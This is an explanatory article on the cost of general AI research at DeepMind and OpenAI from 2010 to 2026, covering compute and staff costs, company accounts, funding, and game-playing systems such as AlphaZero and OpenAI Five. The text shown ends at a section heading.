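# DeepMind, OpenAI and the cost of general AI research, 2010 to 2026

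## General AI, special-purpose AI and what the money pays for

DeepMind and OpenAI are artificial intelligence laboratories whose founders wanted to build machines able to do many kinds of intellectual work. Most AI systems have been built for narrower tasks, such as ranking search results, spotting fraud or forecasting the weather, and a small team can often build one on a modest budget. Pursuing general AI has required far more money. Christopher, in *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s IPO plans mean for the future*, put OpenAI's total fundraising by June 2026 at more than $185 billion. Computing is the largest expense for such laboratories.

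DeepMind started in London in 2010 to build general AI systems, and it tested its early programs on games. Google bought it in 2014 and in 2023 formed Google DeepMind by merging it with Google Brain, an in-house team that had invented the Transformer, the neural-network design underneath almost all large language models. Google DeepMind's *Finding humour in AI* gives the laboratory's mission as "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". Alphabet, Google's listed parent company, is the laboratory's sole owner.

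OpenAI's ownership is more complicated. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. That term has no agreed definition; Christopher describes it as a broadly capable computer system that is smarter than humans at all cognitive work. The nonprofit added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise more money. Since October 2025 the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled a public benefit corporation, a company that must advance a stated public purpose as well as earn a return. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the stakes at that date as 26% for the Foundation, roughly 27% for Microsoft and 47% for employees, former employees and other investors. These stakes must have shifted since, because OpenAI raised another $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Eadicicco and Duffy's *OpenAI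 files for IPO* (2026). By October the Japanese group SoftBank held about 13%, according to Agência Estado's *SoftBank investe mais US$ 10 bilhões na OpenAI*. The Foundation keeps control whatever the size of its stake, because it has special voting rights to appoint the company's directors and replace them at any time.

### General models and narrow products

A general AI model is a single trained model meant for many kinds of task. OpenAI's GPT, for example, can draft a letter, translate it, write a computer program and explain a tax rule. A special-purpose AI system is trained for one task or field. AlphaFold, which DeepMind launched in 2020, predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins but cannot write a letter.

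An organisation can work on both general and special-purpose AI. DeepMind built AlphaFold while it was pursuing general AI. Its parent company, Alphabet, also owns Waymo, whose driverless taxis depend on AI developed for driving.

A narrow product can also use a general model. Suppose a company sells software that checks commercial leases for lawyers. In 2015 it would probably have had to collect thousands of leases and train its own system. Now, instead of training a model, it can send each lease to a general one, add its own instructions and checks, and pay the model's developer for the amount of text sent and received. Businesses of this kind are applied companies, and many now exist.

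Applied companies' suppliers are the frontier labs, the organisations that train general models at or near the best level yet reached. One is Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. Its model is called Claude. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reported that the number of organisations paying Anthropic $100,000 or more a year had grown from under 1,000 to almost 12,000 within twelve months. Only some of those are applied companies, since many firms use Claude for their own office work and programming. The labs also sell directly to end users. OpenAI has developed tools for government, health and finance, so an applied company's supplier may also compete for its customers.

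### Four kinds of cost

Developing AI takes chips and data centres, machine time, staff and data.

The chips are accelerators, processors that do very large numbers of multiplications at once. Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best known. They need servers around them, fast links between them, and a building with power and cooling. *The finances of AI*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Servers account for 60% of the total cost of owning it. Instead of building a data centre, a lab can buy machine time, usually from a cloud provider that owns one. The time is priced per chip-hour, the use of one chip for one hour.

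Research staff are expensive relative to their number, because the labs compete for a small pool of researchers and pay them partly in shares. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the full development cost of four models released between 2020 and 2023, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Research staff made up 29% to 49% of the cost, or at most a third if their shares are excluded. Computing hardware made up 47% to 64%. Energy made up only 2% to 6%, although finding enough power in one place can still delay a project.

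Data is the hardest of the four to price. It includes text, images and recordings that a lab collects or licenses, and examples that it pays people to write or grade. Cottier and colleagues left the cost of acquiring data out of their estimates. Labs also use existing models to generate training data, and that expense isn't separated from the rest of the computing bill.

In training, a computer adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model does well on its training data. The final training run produces the model that the lab releases. Before that, the lab runs experiments, which include small tests of an idea, runs that fail, and whole models that it never releases. Research compute is the machine time used for all of this, including the final runs, which took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Labs use scaling laws to help decide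 how large to make the final runs. These are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and training compute.

Inference is running a trained model to answer requests. Its cost continues after the final training run ends and grows with every user. Epoch AI (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent $4 billion on inference from August to December 2025, when GPT-5 was its newest main model, against revenue of $6 billion. This covered both free and paying users. Because the same chips can both train models and serve customers, the division between research and inference spending depends partly on how a company chooses to allocate a shared cost. Anthropic manages its compute as a single resource for all its work and does not disclose how it makes the split, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

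Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* compares whole companies instead of single models: Anthropic and two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. At all three, compute cost more than salaries, marketing and everything else together. The underlying figures, which Epoch AI took from press reports for Anthropic and from stock-exchange documents for the other two, are in millions of dollars:

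| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Research compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Inference compute | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 | 48 | 72 |
| Other | not separate | 86 | 48 |
| All expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

Compute makes up about 70% of expenses at Anthropic, 57% at MiniMax and 62% at Z.ai. The Anthropic column leaves nothing for rent, marketing or legal fees, so its staff figure probably includes some of those costs.

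### Renting chips and owning them

Two labs can run the same experiments on the same number of chips and publish very different financial accounts, because one rents its machines and the other buys them. Rent is an operating cost, which reduces profit in the period when the lab has the use of the machines. A purchase is capital expenditure. The company pays at once but spreads the charge against profit, called depreciation, over the years it expects the equipment to last. According to Alphabet's *Financial Statements Glossary*, servers generally last six years and lose the same amount of value each year, while buildings last between seven and 40 years. Depreciation begins only when a machine is ready for use, so servers still being assembled do not yet reduce profit.

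In an invented example, one lab buys $6 billion of servers and another rents identical machines for $1.8 billion a year. In the first full year, the buyer reports capital expenditure of $6 billion and depreciation of $1 billion, while the renter reports no capital expenditure and an operating cost of $1.8 billion. The buyer looks thriftier by operating profit or loss, but far more extravagant by free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital expenditure. After six years the renter has paid $10.8 billion for machines that cost the buyer $6 billion, but the rent also covered the landlord's profit and the electricity, building and repairs that the buyer had to pay for separately.

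OpenAI has mostly rented the data centres it uses. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft owned those OpenAI used for training, research and inference in 2024. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which draws on accounts that the writer Ed Zitron made public.

DeepMind's budget can't be worked out from the accounts of its owner, Alphabet. Alphabet's capital expenditure pays for offices and for machines that run Search, YouTube and Google's cloud business as well as AI research. The depreciation on all this goes partly into the cost of revenue and partly into research and development. Alphabet books the cost of developing its general AI models under "Alphabet-level activities", in the same line as philanthropy, some legal fines and a share of the finance department's costs. Newspapers sometimes compare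 OpenAI's operating loss with Alphabet's capital expenditure, which is misleading because the loss is a shortfall for a single year, while the expenditure buys assets that many businesses will use for many years.

The table above has the same problem on a small scale. MiniMax rents all its research compute from cloud providers. Z.ai owns some hardware, and Denain and Wu (2026) point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that its reported research compute counts only fees to outside suppliers. The two columns therefore measure slightly different things, and Z.ai's true figure is higher by an unknown amount.

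Headlines about AI spending often mix long-term commitments with money already spent. Anthropic has relied on cloud providers, but around the end of September 2026 it began to sign five-year leases for data centres that partners will set up and manage for it. According to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, the rent comes to $125.2 billion before interest. The $567 billion is the upper estimate of everything the company has committed to pay for future compute and infrastructure. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.95 billion. Anthropic records its compute expense as the capacity becomes available, so even a very large commitment can have no effect on this year's operating result.

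### The price of a training run

For a single training run there is a way round the accounts, which is to count the arithmetic and price it. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. Denain and Wu use this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price of a chip-hour

Peak chip speed is the most operations a chip can perform per second. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak the chip reaches in practice. It is well below one because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The factor of 3,600 converts seconds to hours. Denain and Wu use the peak speed of Nvidia's H800 chip, 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. They assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% for the main stages of training and a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour.

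At 35% utilisation, each chip performs about 1.25 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. A run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, needs about 16 million chip-hours and costs about $32 million at $2 per chip-hour. A cluster of 10,000 chips would finish it in a little over two months. A run of 1 × 10²² FLOP, which is more typical of a special-purpose system, needs about 8,000 chip-hours and costs about $16,000 at the same rate. It would take just over five days on 64 chips. The larger run costs 2,000 times as much because it requires 2,000 times as many operations, and the formula uses the same cost per operation for a run of any size.

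Both sums are estimates, not bills for actual models, and are sensitive to the assumptions. A utilisation of 35% is at the top of Denain and Wu's range. The larger run would cost about $112 million at 15% utilisation and $3 an hour, or about $24 million at 35% and $1.50.

Cottier and colleagues instead started from the purchase price of the hardware and added energy, estimating that the final training run cost $40 million for GPT-4 and $30 million for Gemini Ultra. For the hardware, they counted only the value the chips lost during each run, assuming that a chip loses 28% of its value in its first year. Under Alphabet's six-year rule, it would lose 17%. They estimated that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, twenty times their estimate for the run. A lab can avoid that expense by renting, but someone has to buy the hardware before training can start.

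The $32 million and the $16,000 exclude experiments, failed runs, staff, data and inference after release. Cottier and colleagues put the hardware cost of developing GPT-4, including experiments but not salaries, at $90 million. The omissions matter proportionally more for the small run. Cottier and colleagues took the median pay of an AI researcher or engineer to be $330,000 a year, including shares. At that rate, $16,000 pays for about two and a half weeks of one person's work. A special-purpose system of this size may easily cost more in salaries and data than in computing.

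## DeepMind as a start-up and as a Google subsidiary, 2010 to 2021

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman registered DeepMind in London in September 2010. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and video game designer before earning a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience. Legg was a researcher at University College London, and Suleyman was an entrepreneur. They had a plan to develop general learning methods and later apply them to practical problems, but no product to show investors. Hassabis says in O'Reilly's *Demis Hassabis* that games were "just our training domain".

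### Raising money without a product

The founders looked for their first large investor in America. Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected machines to overtake human intelligence. There they met Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who introduced them to Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. This account comes from Millicosm's *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's book about Hassabis. Thiel wanted the company to move to Silicon Valley, and according to Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*, Hassabis had to persuade him that it could succeed in London.

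DeepMind raised little money at first. Its *Unaudited Financial Statements* (2012) show that it raised about £2.0 million by selling shares and lost £293,373 in the year to September 2011. It issued more shares early in 2012, according to the Companies House register entry *DeepMind Technologies Limited*, and had £13.7 million in cash by the end of that year. Its directors by then included Luke Nosek of Thiel's Founders Fund and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. Tallinn wrote in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that his fund missed the first round, joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1% of the company.

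In 2013 DeepMind raised nearly £25 million from shareholders and lost £6.6 million. DeepMind (2014) reported that its share premium, the amount shareholders had paid above the face value of their shares, rose from £16.7 million to £41.4 million during the year, while its accumulated loss rose from £2.3 million to £8.9 million. It finished the year with £32.0 million in the bank, which would have lasted almost five years at that rate of loss.

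### Why the founders sold, and for how much

DeepMind was therefore in no danger of running out of cash when Google bought it in January 2014, but it had difficulty paying for growth. A LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's book reports that Thiel stopped investing by late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream for him. Hassabis disliked spending so much time on fundraising. He was unenthusiastic about joining Google, but gave up a good deal of control to get on with the research. Google could also supply far more computers than a start-up with £32 million could buy.

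The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics* describes a bidding war for DeepMind between Google's founders, Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. It says DeepMind had not yet done anything of note, which is a little unfair, since the company had published its first Atari results the month before the sale.

Google confirmed the purchase but not the price. Reports at the time, summarised by MrWeb, put it at $400 million to $500 million. Later articles give £400 million, $600 million or $650 million, though some of the disagreement is only about exchange rates. A pound was worth about $1.65 in January 2014, which made £400 million about $660 million. Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research* converted the same £400 million to $525 million in 2017, after the pound had fallen. Pulse converted $600 million to £463 million. Apart from these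 conversions, the first reports were at least $100 million lower than the later ones.

Google paid £400 million for DeepMind, nearly ten times what investors had put in. Pulse took the shareholdings from DeepMind's annual return. Founders Fund held 27%, more than any one founder but less than the three founders together. Hassabis held 21%, Suleyman 5% and Legg 4%. Musk held 3%, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, held under 0.1%. The Spectator's figure of $136 million for Hassabis is his 21% of $650 million.

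### Learning Atari games from the screen

The Atari program used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Here the reward was the game's score. The program received the last four frames of the screen, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels in shades of grey, and a neural network turned them into one number for each move of the joystick. That number, called Q, was an estimate of all the points the program would go on to win if it made the move. After each move the program adjusted its estimate towards a target:

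target = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward that followed the move, s′ is the new screen, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate for any move a′ available there. The discount γ was 0.99, so later points counted for slightly less. Suppose a shot takes a second to hit its target. At first only the frame just before the hit gets a high estimate. The frame before that then gets one too, because it leads to a frame with a high estimate, and over many games the high estimates spread back to the moment of firing. Successive frames are poor training material because they are nearly identical, so the program stored its past experience and trained on random samples from it.

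Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues tested the method on seven games in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). It did better than earlier methods on six of them and better than an expert human player on three. Their *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015) extended the test to 49 games. The program beat earlier learning methods on 43 and reached more than 75% of a professional games tester's score on 29. It scored nothing on *Montezuma's Revenge*, because it learned from points and a player of that game has to complete a long series of correct moves before earning any.

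The method was general in that DeepMind used the same network design and settings for all 49 games and told the program nothing about the rules. But it trained a new network for each game, and the network that had learned *Breakout* could not play *Pong*. Training took 50 million frames per game, or about 38 days of play. In a 2016 follow-up, Mnih and colleagues listed the training time as eight days on one GPU, so training all 49 networks on a single GPU would have taken a little over a year.

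### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Go was harder because it has too many possible positions to search exhaustively, and because it is difficult to judge who is winning mid-game. AlphaGo had one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. Silver, Huang and colleagues describe the training in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016). They first trained the move network on some 30 million positions from games between strong human players, until it could predict the human's move 57% of the time, and then improved it by having it play earlier versions of itself. They trained the second network to predict the winner, using another 30 million positions from self-play. During a match, AlphaGo looked ahead by trying out sequences of moves, and used both networks to decide which were worth following.

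AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1. The published training stages add up to about 29 days on 50 GPUs, or four years on one GPU. The version that played Fan Hui used 176 GPUs and 1,202 CPUs during the games. AlphaGo could play only Go, and it depended on records of human games and on features of the board that its designers had chosen.

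AlphaZero removed the human games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (2018), gave it only the rules. It began by playing at random against itself. A single network now did both jobs, giving a probability for each legal move (p) and a forecast of the result (v). Before every move the program used the network to guide a search through 800 simulated continuations. Then it trained the network to reduce the following error, with a small extra penalty to keep the parameters from growing too large:

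error = (z − v)² − π · log p

The first part compares the forecast with the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. In the second part, π is the share of the search that went to each move. The search usually finds better moves than the network does alone, so learning to imitate the search improves the network, and the next search uses the improved network.

AlphaZero played 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, then the leading program, winning 155 and losing six. In shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, it won 91% of its games against the champion program Elmo, and in Go it won 61% against an earlier DeepMind program, AlphaGo Zero. The researchers used almost the same settings for all three games, changing only the amount of random exploration and the schedule for reducing the size of adjustments to the network during training.

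DeepMind used one method, AlphaZero, for all three games, but it still trained a separate network for each, and nothing the chess network learned was of any use to the Go network. Few practical problems meet both of the method's requirements: exact rules, so that the program can simulate what would follow a move, and an unambiguous result at the end.

By this stage DeepMind was using far more computing power. It used 5,000 of Google's first-generation TPUs to generate the self-play games and 16 newer ones to train the network. Training took nine hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. Counting only the 5,000 chips, the Go run used about 1.6 million chip-hours, or 178 years on one chip, compared with four years for the original AlphaGo. A start-up would have thought hard about renting machines for such a run, but Google already owned the chips.

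### The accounts from 2014 to 2021

As a British company, DeepMind had to publish accounts even after Google bought it. The table gives its results in millions of pounds. DeepMind (2016) reported the expenses for 2014 and 2015. Turnover and expenses for 2016 come from DeepMind's *Report and Financial Statements* (2017), and the figures for later years come from the equivalent filings for 2017, 2019, 2020 and 2021.

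| Year | Turnover | Expenses | Staff and related costs, within expenses | Profit or loss after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0 | 38 | not available | −38 (before interest and tax) |
| 2015 | 0 | 54 | 44 | −54 |
| 2016 | 40 | 164 | 105 | −124 |
| 2017 | 54 | 334 | 200 | −302 |
| 2018 | 103 | 568 | 398 | −470 |
| 2019 | 266 | 717 | 467 | −477 |
| 2020 | 826 | 780 | 473 | 44 |
| 2021 | 1,365 | 1,254 | 969 | 102 |

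The staff cost figures for 2015 and 2016 come from Quartz, the 2017 figure from Business Insider, the 2018 figure from Lanxon (2019), *Alphabet’s DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million*, and the 2019 and 2020 figures from Analytics Drift. They include travel and some office equipment as well as pay. The 2021 figure comes from the following year's accounts. DeepMind gave stock as one reason for its higher staff costs in 2021.

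DeepMind's expenses rose more than thirteenfold between 2015 and 2019, and staff costs made up most of them in every year with a figure available. The company had fewer than 100 people when Google bought it and more than 1,000 by 2021. According to Hellard's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit*, many of its researchers earned £1 million a year or more.

Google covered the losses partly by lending. Lanxon reported that at the end of 2018 DeepMind had debts of £1.04 billion due within a year, including an £883 million loan from its owner. DeepMind could not have repaid these debts out of its turnover of £103 million. During 2019 one of Google's Irish companies waived the loans and the interest on them, £1.1 billion in all, according to *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount* (Thomson, 2020).

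A year later DeepMind made its first profit, £43.8 million, because turnover tripled in 2020 while expenses rose by only 9%. The waiver did not contribute to the profit. Under DeepMind's accounting rules, a debt that a parent company forgives counts as new capital from the owner and does not pass through profit and loss.

That turnover was money from other Alphabet companies. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023) state that the company set its fee at the expenses of the research plus a margin. The figures for 2020 and 2021 fit this rule, with turnover about 6% above expenses in 2020 and 9% above them in 2021. The payments had covered only 16% of expenses in 2017 and 37% in 2019, and Alphabet had lent DeepMind the difference.

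A fee of this kind guarantees a profit, and at a fixed margin the profit grows as the laboratory spends more. The profit is therefore not evidence that the research paid for itself. That depends on what Alphabet earned or saved by using DeepMind's work, a figure that does not appear in the accounts. A source quoted by Hellard told CNBC that the payments for internal services could be "entirely arbitrary". "Arbitrary" may be too strong for a fee tied to costs, but the fee was not a price that an outside customer had agreed to pay.

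### How much of the computing is in the accounts

DeepMind owned almost no computers. At the end of 2021 its IT equipment had a book value of £2,000. It used 2.7 million kilowatt-hours of energy that year, an average of about 300 kilowatts. That figure evidently covers its offices but not Google's data centres.

DeepMind's expenses include some charge for Google's machines. In 2016 it paid a management fee of £41.1 million, which Quartz reported covered property and the running and maintenance of computer systems. DeepMind named "technical infrastructure" as one reason its expenses rose in 2017, 2019 and 2021. But the figures for 2021 have no separate line for computing and do not show how Google set the charge. It may have reflected the full cost of buying and housing the chips, or only the cost of running them.

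Subtracting staff costs from DeepMind's expenses gives a rough ceiling on its computing costs. The remainder, which also includes offices and donations to universities, was £59 million in 2016, £250 million in 2019 and £284 million in 2021. The staff figure may include some computing too, since it covers hardware and software, but most computing costs have to fit within these amounts.

At an assumed price of $1 per chip-hour, the AlphaZero Go run would have cost about $1.6 million, less than 0.5 per cent of DeepMind's expenses in 2017. The famous runs were a tiny part of DeepMind's costs. Most of the money went on staff and on experiments that either led up to those runs or produced no useful results.

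### Attempts to earn from applied work

DeepMind's best-known work for Google was on cooling its data centres. It trained neural networks on readings from thousands of sensors to predict how changes to pumps, fans or chillers would affect energy use. Evans and Gao reported in *DeepMind AI reduces Google data centre cooling bill by 40%* (2016) that the system cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%, but they did not say how much money this saved. DeepMind also gave the Google Assistant a more natural voice (City A.M., *Google AI unit reports huge losses*). Business Insider linked the rise in DeepMind's turnover in 2017 to such work. Turnover that year was still only £54 million, against expenses of £334 million.

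Health care was DeepMind's main attempt to find users outside Google. In 2015 it began working with the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, on Streams, a phone app that warned doctors when a patient's kidneys were failing. The app used a fixed formula from the National Health Service rather than machine learning. DeepMind's medical research was more ambitious, and included programs to diagnose eye disease, mark out head and neck cancers on scans, and predict kidney injury before it happened. Quartz noted that all of DeepMind's turnover in 2016 came from Alphabet, so the health work brought in no outside income that year.

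Streams also damaged the company's reputation. In July 2017 Britain's data protection regulator found that the Royal Free had broken the law by giving DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind's legal fees had already risen from £144,881 in 2015 to £658,144 in 2016. By the end of 2019 it had handed its NHS contracts to Google. A law firm brought a claim over the data in 2021, and the courts dismissed a later version of the claim.

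### Arguments over Google's patience

Google could easily afford DeepMind. In 2016 the laboratory lost the equivalent of $162 million, while Alphabet earned $19 billion. Its 2019 loss of about $649 million was still under 2% of Alphabet's profit that year. Supporters could add that Google gained researchers whom its competitors would otherwise have hired, and methods it might use across its very large business. A small improvement to Search or to its data centres can be worth more than a start-up could earn by selling the same technique. At the end of 2020, AlphaFold also gave DeepMind a scientific result that mattered outside games.

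The sceptics' simplest objection was that the losses kept growing with no sign of stopping. In 2017 Quartz questioned how long Alphabet's investors would tolerate them. After the loan waiver, the magazine CFO quoted Business Insider's view that there was little sign of a profit "any time soon". The next set of accounts showed a profit because of the fee, which is a good reason not to judge the research by profit or loss at all.

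Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued in *DeepMind's Losses and the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that DeepMind had staked too much on deep reinforcement learning, which needs huge amounts of practice and often fails when the task changes slightly. DeepMind's record partly supports him. After nearly a decade it had general methods, but its celebrated results had come from systems that each did one thing, such as the separate networks for each Atari game and each board game. The LessWrong review adds that around 2019 DeepMind underestimated how much it could gain from making models larger, and fell behind for a while.

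TechTalks' *DeepMind becomes profitable—and more enmeshed in Google's business* (2021) raised a worry about DeepMind's position, arguing that if the laboratory really had found a way to profit, it had done so by tying itself to Google's products and business model.

The founders had been trying for years to loosen that tie, an effort Olson described in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Google Unit DeepMind Tried—and Failed—to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). The founders thought that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Among other ideas, they proposed the kind of legal structure that nonprofit groups use. This was a lot to ask of Alphabet, which would have kept paying for a laboratory it no longer fully controlled, and the founders had no other source of income to bargain with. In April 2021 Hassabis told the staff that the talks were over. An ethics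 board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses.

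## OpenAI from charity to capped-profit company, 2015 to 2019

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about AI. He thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing it, and wanted "someone other than Google" to do so first. Google had bought DeepMind 16 months earlier. Altman proposed a nonprofit that would hold the technology on behalf of the world, with researchers earning about as much as they would at a start-up. The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives*, a collection of messages that emerged from a later lawsuit. By June he was thinking of a team of seven to ten researchers and a board of five, including Musk, Bill Gates and himself.

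Musk already distrusted Google. Years later he told an interviewer that OpenAI existed because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, did not take AI safety seriously enough. A charity has no shareholders, so no company could buy OpenAI as Google had bought DeepMind. But in November 2015 Musk told Altman that an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably work better.

The founders announced OpenAI in December 2015, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs. Greg Brockman ran the technical side and Ilya Sutskever, who came from Google, directed the research. ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* describes the founders' 2016 application for tax exemption. They planned to build a program that could learn many games, a robot for housework, and software that could follow complex instructions in ordinary language. They did not plan to develop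 commercial products or enter joint ventures with for-profit companies.

### A billion dollars pledged, $133 million received

Altman and Brockman first planned to raise $100 million. According to OpenAI (2024), published after Musk sued the company, he thought that figure would sound hopeless and told them to announce $1 billion, promising to cover whatever other donors did not. The founders then announced that donors had committed $1 billion.

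Donors gave $133.2 million between 2016 and 2020, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2025). That is 13% of the announced sum. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts Musk's share at $38 million, or 29% of the donations. In 2024, OpenAI gave less exact figures of under $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

The table compares OpenAI's finances in its first three years with DeepMind's expenses for the same years. OpenAI's figures come from the tax returns in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*. All figures are in millions of dollars, with DeepMind's converted at $1.30 to the pound.

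| Year | Donations to OpenAI | OpenAI's expenses | DeepMind's expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 13.8 | 11.2 | 213 |
| 2017 | 33.2 | 28.7 | 434 |
| 2018 | 49.9 | 51.5 | 738 |

DeepMind spent 19 times as much as OpenAI in 2016 and about 14 times as much in 2018. The comparison ends in 2018 because OpenAI moved most of its work into a new company in 2019, and the charity's own expenses fell to $3.3 million. The 2018 donations include $20 million that a donor had pledged the year before.

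OpenAI at first spent mainly on people. Sutskever alone earned $1.9 million in 2016, a sixth of the budget. By 2018 OpenAI had 113 employees. Civic Intelligence's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, which breaks down the 2018 return, puts pay and benefits at $15.4 million, or 30% of expenses. At DeepMind, staff and related costs were 70% of expenses.

The breakdown does not list cloud computing separately. Its named items total $20.7 million, leaving $30.8 million unlabeled. Most of that probably went to renting computers, since it is hard to see what else a laboratory of 113 people could have bought with it. DeepMind's non-staff costs, including any charge for Google's machines, were about $220 million in 2018.

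Brockman gave a different figure in court, testifying that OpenAI spent roughly $30 million on computing in 2017 (Quartz, 2026). The tax return for that year shows total expenses of $28.7 million, at least half of it salaries. He may have been thinking of 2018, or counting the machines at their list price, which was much more than OpenAI was paying.

### Cheap machines from Microsoft

In 2016 Microsoft agreed to supply OpenAI with $60 million of Azure, its cloud computing service, for $10 million. Musk had called Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, to get the discount. According to internal Microsoft emails cited in PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now*, OpenAI's price was $0.24 per GPU-hour, against a list price of $1.15. Microsoft expected to lose $15 million over three years, and OpenAI was on course to use up the allowance in half that time.

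OpenAI's accounts therefore understate how much computing it used in these years. Microsoft paid for part of that computing, much as Google paid for DeepMind's, but Microsoft owned no share of the results and could stop paying at any time.

### Learning Dota 2 by self-play

OpenAI used much of its computing power on *Dota 2*, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Each player controls one character and can see only the parts of the map near their own side. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, the program that eventually played the game. OpenAI Five chose about 20,000 actions in a typical 45-minute game, compared with around 150 moves in a game of Go.

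Like AlphaZero, the program learned by playing itself. It started with random parameters and controlled both teams. It earned points for winning, and smaller amounts along the way for things such as collecting gold or destroying a tower. The network also predicted how many points were still to come, so that after each stretch of play the program could work out

advantage = points that followed − points predicted

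Training made an action more likely in similar situations when its advantage was positive, and less likely when it was negative. The improved network then played itself again. Its opponent improved at the same rate, so the games stayed close enough to learn from. In a fifth of the games it played older versions of itself, which stopped it from forgetting how to beat tactics it had given up. Unlike AlphaZero, the network didn't search through possible continuations before acting.

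The first version played one against one. In June 2017, Sutskever told Musk that each experiment used more than 1,000 processor cores, with a very small network, and that the five-a-side game would need experiments at least ten times larger. In August the program beat leading professionals at one against one, before a live audience in Seattle. A year later OpenAI used 128,000 cores and 256 GPUs for the five-a-side version, which beat a team of very strong amateurs and then lost to professionals at the game's world championship. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none. OpenAI attributed the improvement since the 2018 defeats mainly to eight times as much training compute.

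Berner and colleagues estimated that adjusting the network took 770 petaflop/s-days, or about 6.7 × 10²² FLOP, over ten months. The team kept changing the program during training, carrying the partly trained network over from each design to the next. They then trained a new network from scratch on the finished design. This took two months and about a fifth of the compute, and the new network won 98% of its games against the version that had beaten OG. The other four-fifths is a fair measure of the extra compute used because the team was still working out the design during training.

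OpenAI Five could play only *Dota 2*, and with only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. The training method was more general, since OpenAI also used the same software to teach a robot hand to turn objects.

The project changed how the staff thought about scale, as emails that OpenAI (2024) published in December 2024 show. In February 2016 Sutskever wrote that large clusters of machines were worth having but mattered less than ideas, which came from top people. By June 2017 he attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. Researchers had learned to use hundreds of GPUs for a single experiment, so a laboratory with a small cluster could no longer keep up by running its experiments for longer.

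In July he asked to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. He estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000. He thought less than $10 billion of hardware would be enough to build artificial general intelligence. Brockman testified that OpenAI expects to spend five times that on computing in 2026 alone.

After the Seattle match, Altman asked Microsoft to support the five-a-side version. He estimated that the computing would cost $300 million at list prices, more than ten times OpenAI's total expenses that year. Even at the old discount, it would have cost about $63 million. Microsoft's managers calculated that the company would lose about $150 million and turned him down. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained in early 2018 that OpenAI was treating Microsoft as "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs".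 OpenAI ended up renting machines from Google, although Altman had proposed the laboratory as an alternative to that company.

### The struggle over money and control

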